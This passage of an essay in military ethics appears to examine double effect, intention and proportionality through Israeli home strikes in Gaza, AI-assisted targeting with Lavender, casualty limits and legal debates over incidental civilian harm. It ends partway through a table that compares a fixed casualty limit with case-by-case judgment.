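Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on double effect, argues that the doctrine groups together cases that have little in common. Defenders use it to explain why someone may bomb a factory, perform risky surgery, give strong painkillers to a dying patient or throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. She argues that a more specific reason justifies the act in each case. The surgeon is reducing the patient's own risk of death, and the doctor treating a dying patient should be following the patient's wishes. McIntyre can make this argument without denying that intentions matter.

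Some of the cases used to illustrate the distinction between intended and foreseen harm do not fit it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others uses his body as a shield, so the harm to him comes from the means he chose. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that if someone else had pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that the pusher intended the harm. A parent who throws a child from a burning building deliberately exposes the child to one danger to save it from a worse one.

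The bombing example is also incomplete, because philosophers who discuss it do not mention a duty to warn civilians or to move them away, although the law of war includes both. The tactical bomber could meet all the traditional conditions without doing either, and still treat the people below badly.

McIntyre suggests that the doctrine's history explains why the cases look alike. Catholic moralists who began with an absolute ban on causing death would have had to condemn self-defence, dangerous surgery and much else. If they applied the ban only to intentional killing, they could call every acceptable death a side effect.

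People may decide that an act is wrong before they decide whether the harm was intended. Research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. Suppose a man diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people would be more inclined to say he meant to kill the workman than if he had been saving five lives, though in both cases the death is a by-product of diverting the trolley. If people call the death intended because they already think the act was wrong, then intention can't be their reason for thinking it wrong.

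Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who defended a strict ban on killing the innocent, complained in 1961 about another abuse of the doctrine. She said some Catholics treated an intention as a private mental act that a person can produce at will, so that someone planning a wrong could make it acceptable by "making a little speech to oneself" about what he really meant to do. A servant might hold the ladder for his burglar master and tell himself he was only trying to keep his job. Anscombe thought this was nonsense, because a person intends the means he takes, whatever he tells himself.

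*What have I done?*, a more recent article that draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, supports her view by arguing that intentions are basically public, like meanings and emotions, and that other people can usually tell what someone is doing and why. On this view, the doctrine cannot justify nearly as much as its later Catholic defenders wanted. The terror bomber cannot change his plan by concentrating on the facility. He chose the facility because the hospital was next to it, and he would have flown elsewhere if the hospital had been empty.

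McIntyre and Anscombe agree that relabelling a killing cannot excuse it. McIntyre doubts that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm explains much, while Anscombe thought we need it to keep the ban on killing innocent people. Her view allowed a pilot to bomb a munitions factory while foreseeing civilian deaths. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, argues that this permission is a weak point in her position, since it seems to rest on the claim that the bomber only foresees those deaths.

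McMahan partly answers McIntyre by asking why we should give up one simple explanation for a long list of unrelated exceptions. But his own version needs exceptions too. Consent might explain the soldier, who chose to sacrifice himself, and many surgical patients. It doesn't explain the child in the burning building, where the obvious justification is that the child would otherwise have died. A defender of the distinction therefore has to accept many of McIntyre's specific reasons. The defender can still claim that, where no such reason applies, it is worse to harm people by using them than to harm them as a side effect, and McIntyre's examples don't refute this narrower claim.

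### Trumbull: why may a bystander be killed at all?

Trumbull attacks the permission that double effect gives to the tactical bomber. His argument starts from self-defence:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed, and loses it only by doing something morally relevant, such as posing an unjust threat.
2. An innocent bystander has done nothing of the kind.
3. Whether the killer intends the death is a fact about the killer, so it cannot remove the bystander's right.
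4. So the absence of intent does not justify killing innocent civilians, even when the military advantage is large.

Most philosophers accept a similar rule in peacetime. If a runaway trolley is about to kill you, you may not save yourself by diverting it onto a bystander. You wouldn't intend her death, but you would be making her die in your place. Trumbull asks why a pilot in war should have more freedom than you do.

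Trumbull adds a case meant to show that killing as a means is not always worse than killing as a side effect. Headquarters has authorised a crew to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that ten children in a nearby school will die. Another aircraft will bomb the factory if this one turns back. One of the pilots suggests first dropping a small bomb on the school, which will probably kill one child but make the others run to safety. Trumbull claims only that this seems better than killing all ten as a side effect, not that it would be permissible. Anyone who bans intended killing absolutely must disagree. Quinn's version of double effect could agree, because it allows direct harm when the reasons are strong enough.

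Trumbull also argues that people intend whatever they knowingly cause. If he drinks a whole bottle of wine, he says, he can't claim the hangover was unintentional. This is less convincing, because although he is responsible for the hangover, he would have been just as happy to drink the wine without getting one.

His alternative is to consider the civilians rather than the attacker. Those who share responsibility for an unjust war, or contribute to it, are to some degree "non-innocent", and harm to them can be justified in proportion. He considers the foreseen killing of innocent civilians wrong, even when the law allows it. Children can hardly be responsible for a war, so on this view the tactical bomber may not destroy the hospital.

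Trumbull still wants to keep the legal rule of proportionality, because he thinks that if the law banned all incidental harm, states would count more civilians as legitimate targets, as they did in the world wars. The rule preserves the distinction between civilians and combatants, even though it permits some wrongful killings. He asks responsible states to do more to protect innocent civilians than the law requires.

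Trumbull knows that judgments about innocence are dangerous. Curtis LeMay, the American general who commanded the firebombing of Tokyo, reportedly said that "there are no innocent civilians". Trumbull also cites a survey experiment in which Americans considered a strike on Taliban leaders that would kill 40 civilians in the same building. Participants were more willing to approve the strike when the civilians were Afghans than when they were Indians or Americans. They tended to assume that the Afghans were helping the Taliban, although nothing in the scenario suggested it. Soldiers would find it very hard to fairly apply a moral theory that depends on how much blame civilians bear.

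Defenders of double effect can accept much of Trumbull's argument, since the doctrine also requires a sufficiently serious reason for the deaths. The dispute is about whether any reason is serious enough when the victim has done nothing to lose her rights.

Most people seem to think that some reasons are strong enough to justify killing innocent people as a side effect. They would divert a trolley from five people onto one, even though that person is innocent too. McMahan suggests that a pilot may kill bystanders as a side effect, even though you may not do so to save yourself, because more is at stake. If blowing up a trolley would save five people and kill one bystander, most would allow it. He also warns against a stricter rule. The Allies killed a vast number of innocent people as a side effect of stopping the Nazis, who would have intentionally killed many more. If such killing is always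 wrong, it is hard to see how the Allies could have fought at all. Trumbull could say that some of the German civilians were not innocent, but this would not cover the children.

### What is left of the doctrine

Some versions of the distinction fail in the face of these arguments. A pilot cannot make a raid permissible by not thinking about the victims. A version that forbids only the deaths a plan strictly requires is not much use either, since it would excuse the terror bomber.

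Anscombe's absolute ban on killing the innocent as an end or a means is still defensible for those who accept its consequences. Under it, a person must refuse any plan that works by killing innocent people, however much good it would do, and must describe his means honestly. Its supporters still need to explain how closely a death must be tied to the chosen means to count as intended, but clear cases such as the cave can be judged without that explanation.

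The comparative version that Quinn began and McMahan revised is easier to defend. If a person's plan deliberately affects people in a way he believes will seriously harm them, and nothing like their consent or guilt cancels the objection, he needs a much stronger justification than he would for causing the same harm as a side effect. FitzPatrick's version instead requires a justification for the act in which the deaths play no useful part.

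All these versions still require the tactical bomber to have a serious enough reason and to look for a less harmful way, and Walzer would add due care. Bennett saw no moral importance in the line between the two pilots, but he required almost as much of both. He wrote that neither may act "without considering the cost to the civilians, without looking for less lethal alternatives".

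## Intention when strikes on homes become routine

Philosophers usually test double effect on one pilot and one raid, but many people shaped the strikes on family homes in Gaza. Israel's military leadership made every fighter a target and set the number of civilians an officer could risk. Officers picked names and bombs, and software signalled when a targeted man came home. Asking what these people would have regarded as success or failure helps show whether they aimed at the families or only foresaw their deaths.

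### Why the army struck men at home

The intelligence officer called A. told +972 Magazine that the army bombed suspected fighters in their homes "as a first option", because "it's much easier to bomb a family's home". The army usually struck at night, when the whole family was home. In earlier wars it had reserved such strikes for senior commanders, because intelligence staff considered them an "especially brutal" way to kill someone.

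The choice of bomb increased the harm. Three intelligence sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior fighters, to save the more expensive ones, and an unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house. The army did not attack junior fighters who lived in high-rises, because killing them there would have taken a more precise "floor bomb". According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families.

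The Israeli military says it weighs each strike separately and denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In December 2023, CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. A spokesperson replied that the army was devoting "vast resources" to minimising harm to civilians whom Hamas had forced to act as human shields.

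### Whether the family's death is a means

All the officers' accounts suggest that the army would still have bombed the house if the fighter's wife, mother and children had gone to a neighbour's for the night. By this counterfactual test, the family's death was not a means of killing him. B. complained that under the limit of five his unit had to give up strikes when the whole family was in. He saw their presence as an obstacle, whereas a terror bomber would have preferred it. His testimony is fairly good evidence, because he had no wish to excuse the policy, which he later called "disproportionate".

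The army did benefit from family life in one way. A man comes home partly because his family is there, and the tracking programs worked because almost everyone in Gaza had a family house. Someone who shares Warren Quinn's objection to using people might say that the army used wives and children as bait, though the army had not put them there. It took advantage of the man's attachment to them, which is unpleasant, but it did not need them in the house when the bomb fell and would have been just as content to find him alone.

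By the closeness test, however, an officer who chooses an unguided bomb intends all six deaths. He means to bring the house down on the man, and he knows that the children are inside. Bringing a house down on six people is hard to separate from killing them, just as Philippa Foot's explorers could not blow up the man stuck in the cave mouth and claim that they had not meant to kill him.

Defenders of the officer can argue that the explorers' plan requires something to happen to the man's body, while the officer's plan requires nothing to happen to the children. Jeff McMahan's version of double effect probably supports the officer too, since its special objection applies only when the agent intends some effect on the person harmed. The closeness test also seems too broad. It implies that a helicopter crew that fires at an enemy truck, foreseeing the death of a civilian passenger, intends that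 death, though lawyers treat it as a side effect.

The counterfactual test is therefore the better guide to what the officer intends, but passing it does not make the strike permissible. The doctrine also requires him to look for a less harmful way to attack the target, and "easier" is a weak reason for rejecting one. In +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, a source said the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone signal "to save time", when a little more work would have located the target more accurately.

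### What repetition does to foresight

An officer who plans one strike with a 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian can reasonably hope that nobody will die. A commander who approves 100 such strikes cannot. If the strikes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them kills a civilian is:

chance of at least one fatal strike = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of strikes

| Strikes | Chance that at least one kills a civilian | Expected number that do |
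|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10 |

Strikes that rely on the same faulty model are not independent. Their mistakes cluster, so the chance that no civilian dies is somewhat higher than the formula gives. The expected number of fatal strikes is still ten in 100, so when any strikes are fatal, there are more of them on average than the formula gives.

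The home strikes in Gaza often carried a much higher expected toll than this. If officers estimate 7.7 deaths for each of 1,000 strikes, as in the invented house with 24 residents, they are predicting about 7,700 deaths. The total is also far easier to predict than any single result. In the neighbourhood where six houses in ten are empty and a bomb on any of the others kills about 19 people, an officer who bombs one house at random cannot know whether the strike will kill nobody or about 19 people. Over 1,000 independent strikes, the total will very probably lie between 7,100 and 8,300.

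The person who sets the policy can therefore know more about how many people will die than the person who releases a bomb. Some people inside the Israeli system reached the same conclusion without doing the calculation. D., an intelligence source, told +972 Magazine that once every target connected to Hamas was considered legitimate and officers approved almost any civilian toll, it was clear that "thousands of people are going to be killed".

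The same reasoning applies to mistakes about who is a fighter. If one name in ten on a list is wrong, about 100 of every 1,000 strikes will be aimed at the wrong man, though nobody knows which ones. A source who used Lavender, the software that rated people, said "mistakes were treated statistically".

### Whether near-certainty amounts to intention

"Everything is intentional," another source told +972 Magazine. When a three-year-old girl dies in her home, he said, someone in the army has decided that hitting a target was worth her death. Such a death is not an accident, but defenders of double effect would call it a foreseen harm, because the army accepts it as a consequence of hitting the target.

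There is a serious case for treating the 7,700 deaths as intended anyway. A commander who adopts the policy chooses all 1,000 strikes together, and he is almost as sure of the toll as he is that the bombs will explode. He cannot say he hoped for a better result. If even certain foresight never counted as intention, an army could kill any number of people and still say it had aimed at none of them. The International Criminal Court accepts virtual certainty as a form of intent, although the reasons for this rule may have little to do with what people aim at.

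On the other side, the philosophers' original example already included certainty. The tactical bomber knows that the children in the hospital will die, and defenders of the doctrine still say he does not intend their deaths. Repetition makes a harm more certain but does not change its role in the plan. Suppose a health ministry vaccinates ten million people, knowing that each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a reaction. The chance of at least one death is 99.995 per cent, about the same as for the 100 strikes, and nobody thinks the ministry intends to kill.

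Unlike the families in Gaza, the people who take the vaccine stand to benefit from it and can usually refuse it. This difference matters a great deal to whether the deaths are justified, but it does not show that anyone intended them.

The second argument seems right about what intention is, but the total number of deaths still changes the moral position of the people in charge. They can no longer blame chance, and they have to weigh some 7,700 deaths against everything that 1,000 strikes achieve. If most of the targets are junior men, that may be much harder to justify than one strike on an enemy commander. Commanders who see the results after a month and keep the same method also show how little weight they give to the deaths. They may be indifferent to the deaths without intending them as terror bombers do, but the doctrine's fourth condition, a grave enough reason, rules out indifference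 too.

### Crawford on accidents an army can predict

The American political scientist Neta Crawford examined such deaths in the wars that the United States fought after 2001. Crawford (2013), in *Accountability for Killing*, argues that people too often dismiss foreseeable deaths as accidents. Devitt (2022), writing about responsibility when soldiers work with AI, summarises the three kinds of collateral damage that Crawford distinguishes:

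- Genuine accidents.
- Systemic collateral damage, which comes from an organisation's rules, procedures, training, and choices of weapons and tactics. No one intends it, but people could have foreseen it.
- Proportionality killing, also called double-effect killing, in which commanders expect civilians to die in an attack and accept this as a military necessity.

The family of six, with an estimate of five civilian deaths under a limit of 20, would be a case of proportionality killing. When software marked a man because he was carrying his brother's old phone, the strike on him would look like an accident to the officer who approved it. But the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and had dropped the checks that might have caught the error, so the strike would count as systemic on Crawford's account, a predictable result of the way the army worked. The same goes for the strikes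 in which the phone model greatly underestimated the number of people in a building.

Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, distinguishes accidental from incidental damage and describes four categories: negligent, oblivious, knowing and reckless. These categories describe a person's state of mind, whereas deaths can fall into Crawford's middle category without any individual being careless, since every officer may follow the rules while the rules themselves produce the deaths. Devitt adds that AI could either increase or reduce this kind of harm, depending on the decision system around it.

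Crawford attributes systemic civilian deaths to how an army weighs three aims: sparing civilians, accomplishing the mission and protecting its own soldiers. If it consistently favours the last two, unexpected civilian deaths become a regular part of its operations. She compares the bombing of Bosnia in 1995 with the siege of Fallujah in Iraq in 2004 to show how much commanders' attitudes affect the number of civilians killed. She also holds the military itself responsible, as an imperfect moral agent.

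The philosopher Saba Bazargan (2015), reviewing *Accountability for Killing*, admires the research but objects that blaming the organisation leaves victims with nobody to blame except an abstract body. He argues that if policymakers, commanders and soldiers each bear responsibility according to their part in the deaths and their freedom to act otherwise, no blame is left for the organisation. His account is easier to apply to Gaza, because the reporting identifies people's decisions to approve the use of Lavender without full checks, choose unguided bombs and raise the limit on civilian deaths. The software then repeated the effects of those decisions across thousands of cases.

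### Killing without anger

Other critics think that looking for a bad intention misses what is worst about killing on this scale. The political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz write in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Supporters of these weapons argue that machines might kill fewer civilians because they feel no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of history's worst killing was methodical and calm.

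They object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and efficient elimination matter most, but not to all systems in war, since the laws of war are themselves a kind of system. They argue that intensified systematization reduces the people targeted to members of a category, with no chance to show that they do not belong in it, and wears down the moral agency of those who kill.

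Lavender and similar software are not autonomous weapons by definition, because a person still decides whether to attack. Schwarz nevertheless extends the argument to them in Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, describing them as systems that marginalise human agency in favour of speed and scale. B.'s reason for trusting the software more than a grieving soldier closely fits this description: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." B. saw the coldness as a safeguard against vengeful mistakes, but on Renic and Schwarz's account the ease he describes is the danger.

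One of their historical examples, the British campaign in the Second Boer War, is weaker support. Lord Kitchener's forces swept the country in drives and counted success as a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. But the drives were also meant to clear civilians, including women and children, from the land. Because that harm was intended, the case cannot show what is wrong with a systematic campaign whose planners foresee harm to civilians but don't intend it. The argument about attention is stronger. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name hardly forms any attitude towards the family, so a doctrine that sorts people by their intentions gives little basis for judging that officer.

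### When civilian harm counts as incidental

Lawyers have a parallel dispute about the word "incidental". The proportionality rule covers only incidental harm to civilians. If the civilian deaths in a house are not incidental, the target's value cannot justify them, and the strike is unlawful.

In *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law* (2024), the Italian lawyer Luigi Daniele says that civilian harm must be incidental before its proportionality can be assessed. His original argument is that harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. On this view, an attack is indiscriminate if the army expects, with near certainty, to hit at least as many civilians as military targets. His example is the bombing of a tower full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement.

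Under this thesis, most of the home strikes would be unlawful before anyone weighed civilian deaths against military advantage. A. gave +972 Magazine the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. A. said the ten were usually women and children, and that it was absurd that they made up most of the dead. A strike with those figures would be unlawful whatever the Hamas member's rank. The same would hold for the officer who expects to kill one fighter and five relatives.

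Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, rejects the thesis (Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, 2025). For him, incidental harm is the undesired by-product of an attack on a military target, however large it is and even if it is completely certain. His main arguments are these:

- A 1907 treaty on naval bombardment excused "involuntary" damage, in the French text, while telling commanders to keep it low. They could hardly reduce damage that they did not foresee, so the word must have meant unwanted.
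- National manuals use "incidental" and "collateral" as synonyms, and "collateral" means alongside, with no suggestion of smaller.
- The American method of estimating casualties allows for any number of civilian deaths from an attack on one target.
- Taken literally, the thesis would make it indiscriminate to fire a rocket-propelled grenade at an armoured vehicle if the blast would also break a street light.

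In *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II*, Daniele (2026) calls the street light example a caricature. He had compared the bombing of a crowded tower with area bombardment, which the law forbids when it treats separate targets in a town as one. He accepts that the ban's wording refers to towns and villages and does not compare numbers of civilians with numbers of targets. He does not now insist on a fixed ratio, and may never have done so, but he argues that the size of the expected harm must still matter because at some point the military target becomes a "fig leaf". He cites the 2014 Katanga judgment, in which the International Criminal Court said that an indiscriminate attack may count as an intentional attack on civilians when the damage is great enough.

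In *What We Are Really Arguing About*, Sari (2026) replies that great harm is one piece of evidence about what the attacker wanted, not a threshold that turns one kind of attack into another. He gives up the word "fortuitous", which he had used for incidental harm, because it can suggest that the harm was a surprise. He also denies that commanders can escape blame by saying they did not want to kill anyone. What the attacker did to avoid the harm shows whether it was unwanted, and a party that took no feasible step to spare civilians "can hardly say that their deaths were unwanted".

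Sari's position is the better account of the existing law, and it is less lenient than it first appears. He thinks that levelling a tower full of civilians to reach a handful of fighters would almost certainly be unlawful, because the harm would be excessive and the attacker had failed to reduce it. Under his test, the unguided bombs, the preference for striking at night and the failure to recheck casualty estimates count against the army in the home strikes. The limits and the estimates themselves count in its favour, since a force that wanted to kill families would have had little reason to set a limit of five deaths. Sari adds that failing to take precautions does not prove a deliberate attack on civilians. But he is discussing single attacks, and a failure that an army repeats hundreds of times, knowing the results, is stronger evidence of its attitude than one lapse.

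### Towers as "power targets"

The best evidence of a different aim comes from strikes on tall buildings. +972 Magazine reported in November 2023 that the army had a category called power targets (*matarot otzem*), which included residential towers, banks, universities and government offices. Three intelligence sources who had helped to plan or carry out such strikes in the past said the strikes were meant to shock the population and so put "civil pressure" on Hamas. By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

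The sources said each building had some connection to Hamas or another armed group. One source had orders to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be attributed to Hamas, and understood the floor to be "an excuse". The same source said the aim was to put pressure on the families in the building, and that if the army told the world this, people would see it as terrorism.

The strikes on high-rises do badly on the test that the home strikes passed. In 2021 the army brought down nine high-rises, and a security source said the goal was to put pressure on Hamas and give the Israeli public "a victory image". He said it "didn't work" because Hamas did not care about the buildings or the civilians. The strikes had destroyed the towers and whatever Hamas kept in them, so if he called them a failure, their purpose must have been something other than that destruction. On his account, the residents'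 distress was the means to the army's goal.

But planners could intend that distress without intending deaths. Before October 2023, army rules allowed strikes on power targets only when the buildings were empty. The army telephoned residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left, which took two or three hours. One source said that planners always assumed that no one would die. If his colleagues' account of the purpose is right, the intended harm was the loss of homes and the fear that came with it. McMahan's version of double effect would still object, because this uses harm to civilians as a means. The law also forbids violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians.

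Since October 2023, strikes have destroyed some towers with people inside. On 25 October, an attack destroyed the 12-storey al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning, and residents said about 120 people were buried in the ruins. +972 Magazine assumed that some of these buildings were power targets but could not confirm it. If they were, the army may have kept its earlier aim of causing shock but stopped evacuating residents first. In that case, no source establishes whether the deaths were a foreseen result of saving time or part of the intended shock.

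The military replied that it attacks military targets and not civilians. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said all these strikes had a legitimate military target, though he also said the air force had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The military's spokesperson said the power targets included headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept in residential buildings. The military also said it had held more than 25,000 live phone conversations and sent millions of recorded calls, texts and leaflets to warn people. The sources' knowledge of the purpose came mostly from earlier operations, so their accounts are stronger evidence for 2021 than for 2023.

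The officer who called junior fighters "garbage targets" told +972 Magazine that he found bombing such men at home "more ethical" than toppling evacuated high-rises just to cause destruction. The home strikes killed far more people than toppling an emptied tower would, so he must have been ranking the strikes by their aim rather than their death toll. A defender of double effect might agree with him about the aim, but would hardly conclude that killing a family is better than destroying its empty home.

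### Revenge and quotas

Several of the officers spoke of revenge. D. said the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", but stressed that nobody had told them revenge was the goal. B. recalled a "painful and vindictive" atmosphere in the first days.

If an angry officer strikes a fighter and is not sorry that the family dies too, his feelings are ugly, but the family's death is still not part of his plan. If leaders raised the limit because they wanted families to suffer, the deaths would be their aim. The testimony describes the mood of people who carried out the policy, so it cannot show why the leadership chose 20. The senior officer who explained the change to Kingsley's team said the reason was fear for Israel's survival. That account may be self-serving, but none of the officers described an order that contradicts it.

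A numerical limit can also become a goal, but nothing shows that officers treated the short-lived daily limit of 500 as a quota of deaths. They described pressure for targets, and one source told +972 Magazine that a senior intelligence officer had told his staff the goal was to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible".

A quota of strikes weakens the justification for the families' deaths, though it does not make those deaths intended. The officer who added about 1,200 names to the tracking system because attacks had slowed probably did not want more families to die. But if he was trying to keep the number of attacks up, he had no particular military gain in mind to weigh against those deaths, and double effect permits foreseen harm only for the sake of a serious enough good.

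## Whether a fixed number can express proportionality

An officer who checks five expected deaths against a limit of ten is comparing one number of deaths with another. The legal test is harder because he has to compare the deaths with a military advantage, such as the enemy's loss of one fighter. A limit can replace that comparison only if someone has already made the comparison for a whole class of targets and the result is the same for every target in the class.

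### Comparing things that share no unit

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. People can often compare such values anyway. A woman may not know how much money living near her sick father is worth to her, but still be sure that she wouldn't move abroad for an extra ten dollars a month.

The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for that country, gave similarly clear examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that the people there knit socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. The committee expected disagreement about cases in between. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to put the same relative values on military advantage and civilian harm, and it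 doubted that commanders with different training would always agree. It chose the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, but left open what to count, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger a commander's own forces must accept.

Governments and military lawyers admit the difficulty. According to EuroISME, a society for military ethics, Israel's foreign ministry has written that the proportionality test means balancing "two very different sets of values and objectives". The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* notes that an attacker still has to give the military advantage some value or weight. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, complained that the rule provides no exchange rate. "As a lawyer, I need numbers to work with," he said, because he had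 to instruct soldiers.

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka says no rule such as "2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours" exists, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that people cannot measure something at all because they cannot measure it precisely. This seems right, and it means that for many strikes reasonable commanders could defend a range of figures. An army that fixes its limit at 20 has picked one figure in that range or, if it chose badly, one outside it.

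### Which goods count, and for how much

In law, only military advantage can offset civilian harm, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that this rule applies to every attack, whatever the war's aims. Hurka and Jeff McMahan, however, both argue that moral proportionality depends on those aims.

Hurka counts only the goods that belong to a war's just causes. A war might also end a recession, speed up scientific research or please soldiers who are bored with training, but he thinks none of this could help to justify killing. He divides just causes into two kinds. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify going to war. A contributing cause, such as disarming the aggressor, cannot do so alone but counts once the war is justified. A single attack is justified mainly by its contribution to these causes, and partly by the soldiers' lives and money it saves the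 attacker. Hurka sees no matching restriction on harms, so economic damage counts against a war even though economic gains don't count in its favor.

McMahan's *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks. It argues that an army with unjust aims cannot offset civilian deaths with progress towards those aims, just as a man who murders his rich uncle cannot offset the death with the inheritance. Hurka and McMahan both accept that soldiers without a just cause almost never kill civilians proportionately, but neither wants to write this into law. Hurka thinks soldiers cannot normally be expected to evaluate their country's aims, and McMahan thinks the present rule is probably the least bad option while no institution can reliably tell soldiers whether their war is just.

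The two philosophers disagree about whose lives count for more. Hurka imagines a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill bystanders. Hurka thinks the father may throw it even if it kills somewhat more than one bystander, and that a government may likewise give some extra weight to its own civilians. He doesn't extend this preference to soldiers. Their lives count for more because they are fellow citizens, but for less because they have taken on the risk of death. He thinks these two effects roughly cancel out, so a tactic may not kill significantly more enemy civilians than the soldiers it saves.

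McMahan uses two opposite sets of assumptions to work out how many enemy civilians soldiers may kill for each civilian they save, in a war whose only just cause is to stop the enemy from killing civilians. On the most permissive set, a person may kill up to two bystanders in saving her own life, she can pass this permission to the soldiers who defend her, and they may do a little more for a fellow citizen, so they may kill three enemy civilians for each civilian they save. McMahan doubts, though, that shared citizenship matters when the issue is killing. On the strictest set, which he finds more plausible, nobody may kill even one bystander to save one person. He bases the minimum number that must be saved on the trolley problem, in which most people would kill one to save five by diverting a trolley that is already moving. A bomb creates a new danger, so he suggests that it has to save at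 least six people for each bystander it kills.

Applied to a strike that officers expect to kill 20 civilians, these exchange rates give very different requirements:

| View | Exchange rate | What the strike would have to save |
|---|---|---|
| McMahan's most permissive assumptions | Three killed for each civilian saved | 7 civilians |
| McMahan's strictest assumptions | One killed for every six civilians saved | 120 civilians |
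| Hurka, if the strike only protects soldiers | About one killed for each soldier saved | About 20 soldiers |

Killing one junior fighter probably would not usually meet any of these requirements. McMahan warns that such fine judgments are rarely possible for a single act of war. Critics of his arguments about Gaza also object that he counts only the lives a war saves directly and leaves out deterrence and long-term security. If these goods count, a higher toll might be justifiable, but the comparison would again be between things that share no unit.

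McMahan also questions whether soldiers' safety can always be counted among the benefits that justify civilian deaths. Suppose one killing is proportionate for every five people saved, and soldiers can rescue 100 of their civilians in a mission that will kill 20 enemy civilians. Ten of the soldiers will die on the way unless they defend themselves, which will kill two more enemy civilians. McMahan denies that saving the ten soldiers as well raises the limit from 20 to 22, because they were in no danger until they chose to go. If they can foresee the danger, they may go only if they are willing to lose the ten rather than kill the extra two. An officer who raises the casualty limit to protect his troops is making a trade that McMahan would often reject.

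Some writers hold that an enemy who hides among civilians takes on part of the responsibility for their deaths, so that those deaths weigh less against the attack. Hurka leaves this question open. He finds the view plausible for volunteers who stand around a military base to protect it, but much more doubtful for families whose neighbourhood the enemy has moved into. On the law, the ICTY committee held that such civilians must be included in the calculation even if the other side has failed in its duty to move them. A plain count of expected deaths also includes them, since it does not record why anyone is in the house.

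### One attack or a whole campaign

McMahan's exchange rates are easier to apply to a war than to a strike. He suggests that the best way to judge individual acts may be to judge the whole war after it ends. If the war saved enough people for the number it killed, most of its acts were presumably proportionate too, except any that killed civilians while contributing little or nothing to the strategy.

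JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that the rule covers only single, concrete attacks and that nobody may weigh civilian deaths against "the survival of the state", as it says some Israeli experts have done. The Rome Statute is worded a little more loosely. Gisel notes that it refers to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage", while the Protocol omits "overall".

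The scale at which proportionality is judged affects how many civilian deaths it permits. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, attacking states generally prefer to judge a campaign as a whole, because strikes that harm few civilians can then balance strikes that harm many. It is also a mistake to count the advantage of the whole campaign but the deaths from only one strike. Suppose a commander thinks that destroying a battalion of 500 men could justify 1,000 civilian deaths, an average of two for each man. An officer who credits each strike with the full value of destroying the battalion could accept 1,000 deaths for each man, counting the same advantage 500 times.

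Anyone who measures the advantage over a campaign has to measure the deaths over the same campaign. The ICTY committee seems to have taken a similar view. It read the tribunal's remark about cumulative effects in the Kupreškić case as calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the campaign's goals. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, roughly one for every 21 sorties, and the committee did not think these figures indicated a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties.

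### When a limit gives the same answer as judgment

A casualty limit is a simple rule. If E is the number of civilian deaths officers expect from a strike, and T is the limit for that class of target, the rule is:

approve if E ≤ T

An officer who judges each case has to ask how many expected deaths this particular target could justify. Call his answer M. It may be rough, and another reasonable officer might give a somewhat different one, but it rises with the advantage of hitting the target. He follows this rule:

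approve if E ≤ M

T is the fixed limit on expected civilian deaths per strike, and M is the highest number an officer would judge proportionate to the advantage of hitting a particular target. The limit and the officer's judgment agree about every possible strike on that target only if M equals T. If M is lower than T, the limit allows strikes that he would judge disproportionate, those with estimates above M and up to T. If M is higher, the limit rules out some strikes that he would judge proportionate. For the two to agree across a whole class of targets, M must equal T for each one, so every target must offer the same advantage. The advantage of hitting one more target must also not shrink as the campaign goes on.

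When a limit is too low, the officer sends the request up the chain of command, where a senior officer can still approve it, but when the limit is too high, the strike goes ahead and nobody reviews it.

### The lookout and the anti-tank gunner

The Israeli order of October 2023 put a lookout and a missile gunner in the same class. The lookout watches a street and reports by phone, and his group can replace him in an afternoon. The gunner has had training, carries one of the group's few missiles and may destroy a vehicle with its crew. Suppose a careful commander would accept at most one expected civilian death to kill the lookout and at most 20 to kill the gunner. These figures are invented, and many people would think 20 far too high.

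| Expected civilian deaths | Under a limit of 20 | On judgment, for the lookout | On judgment, for the gunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 5 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 15 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 25 | Ask a senior officer | Refuse | Refuse |

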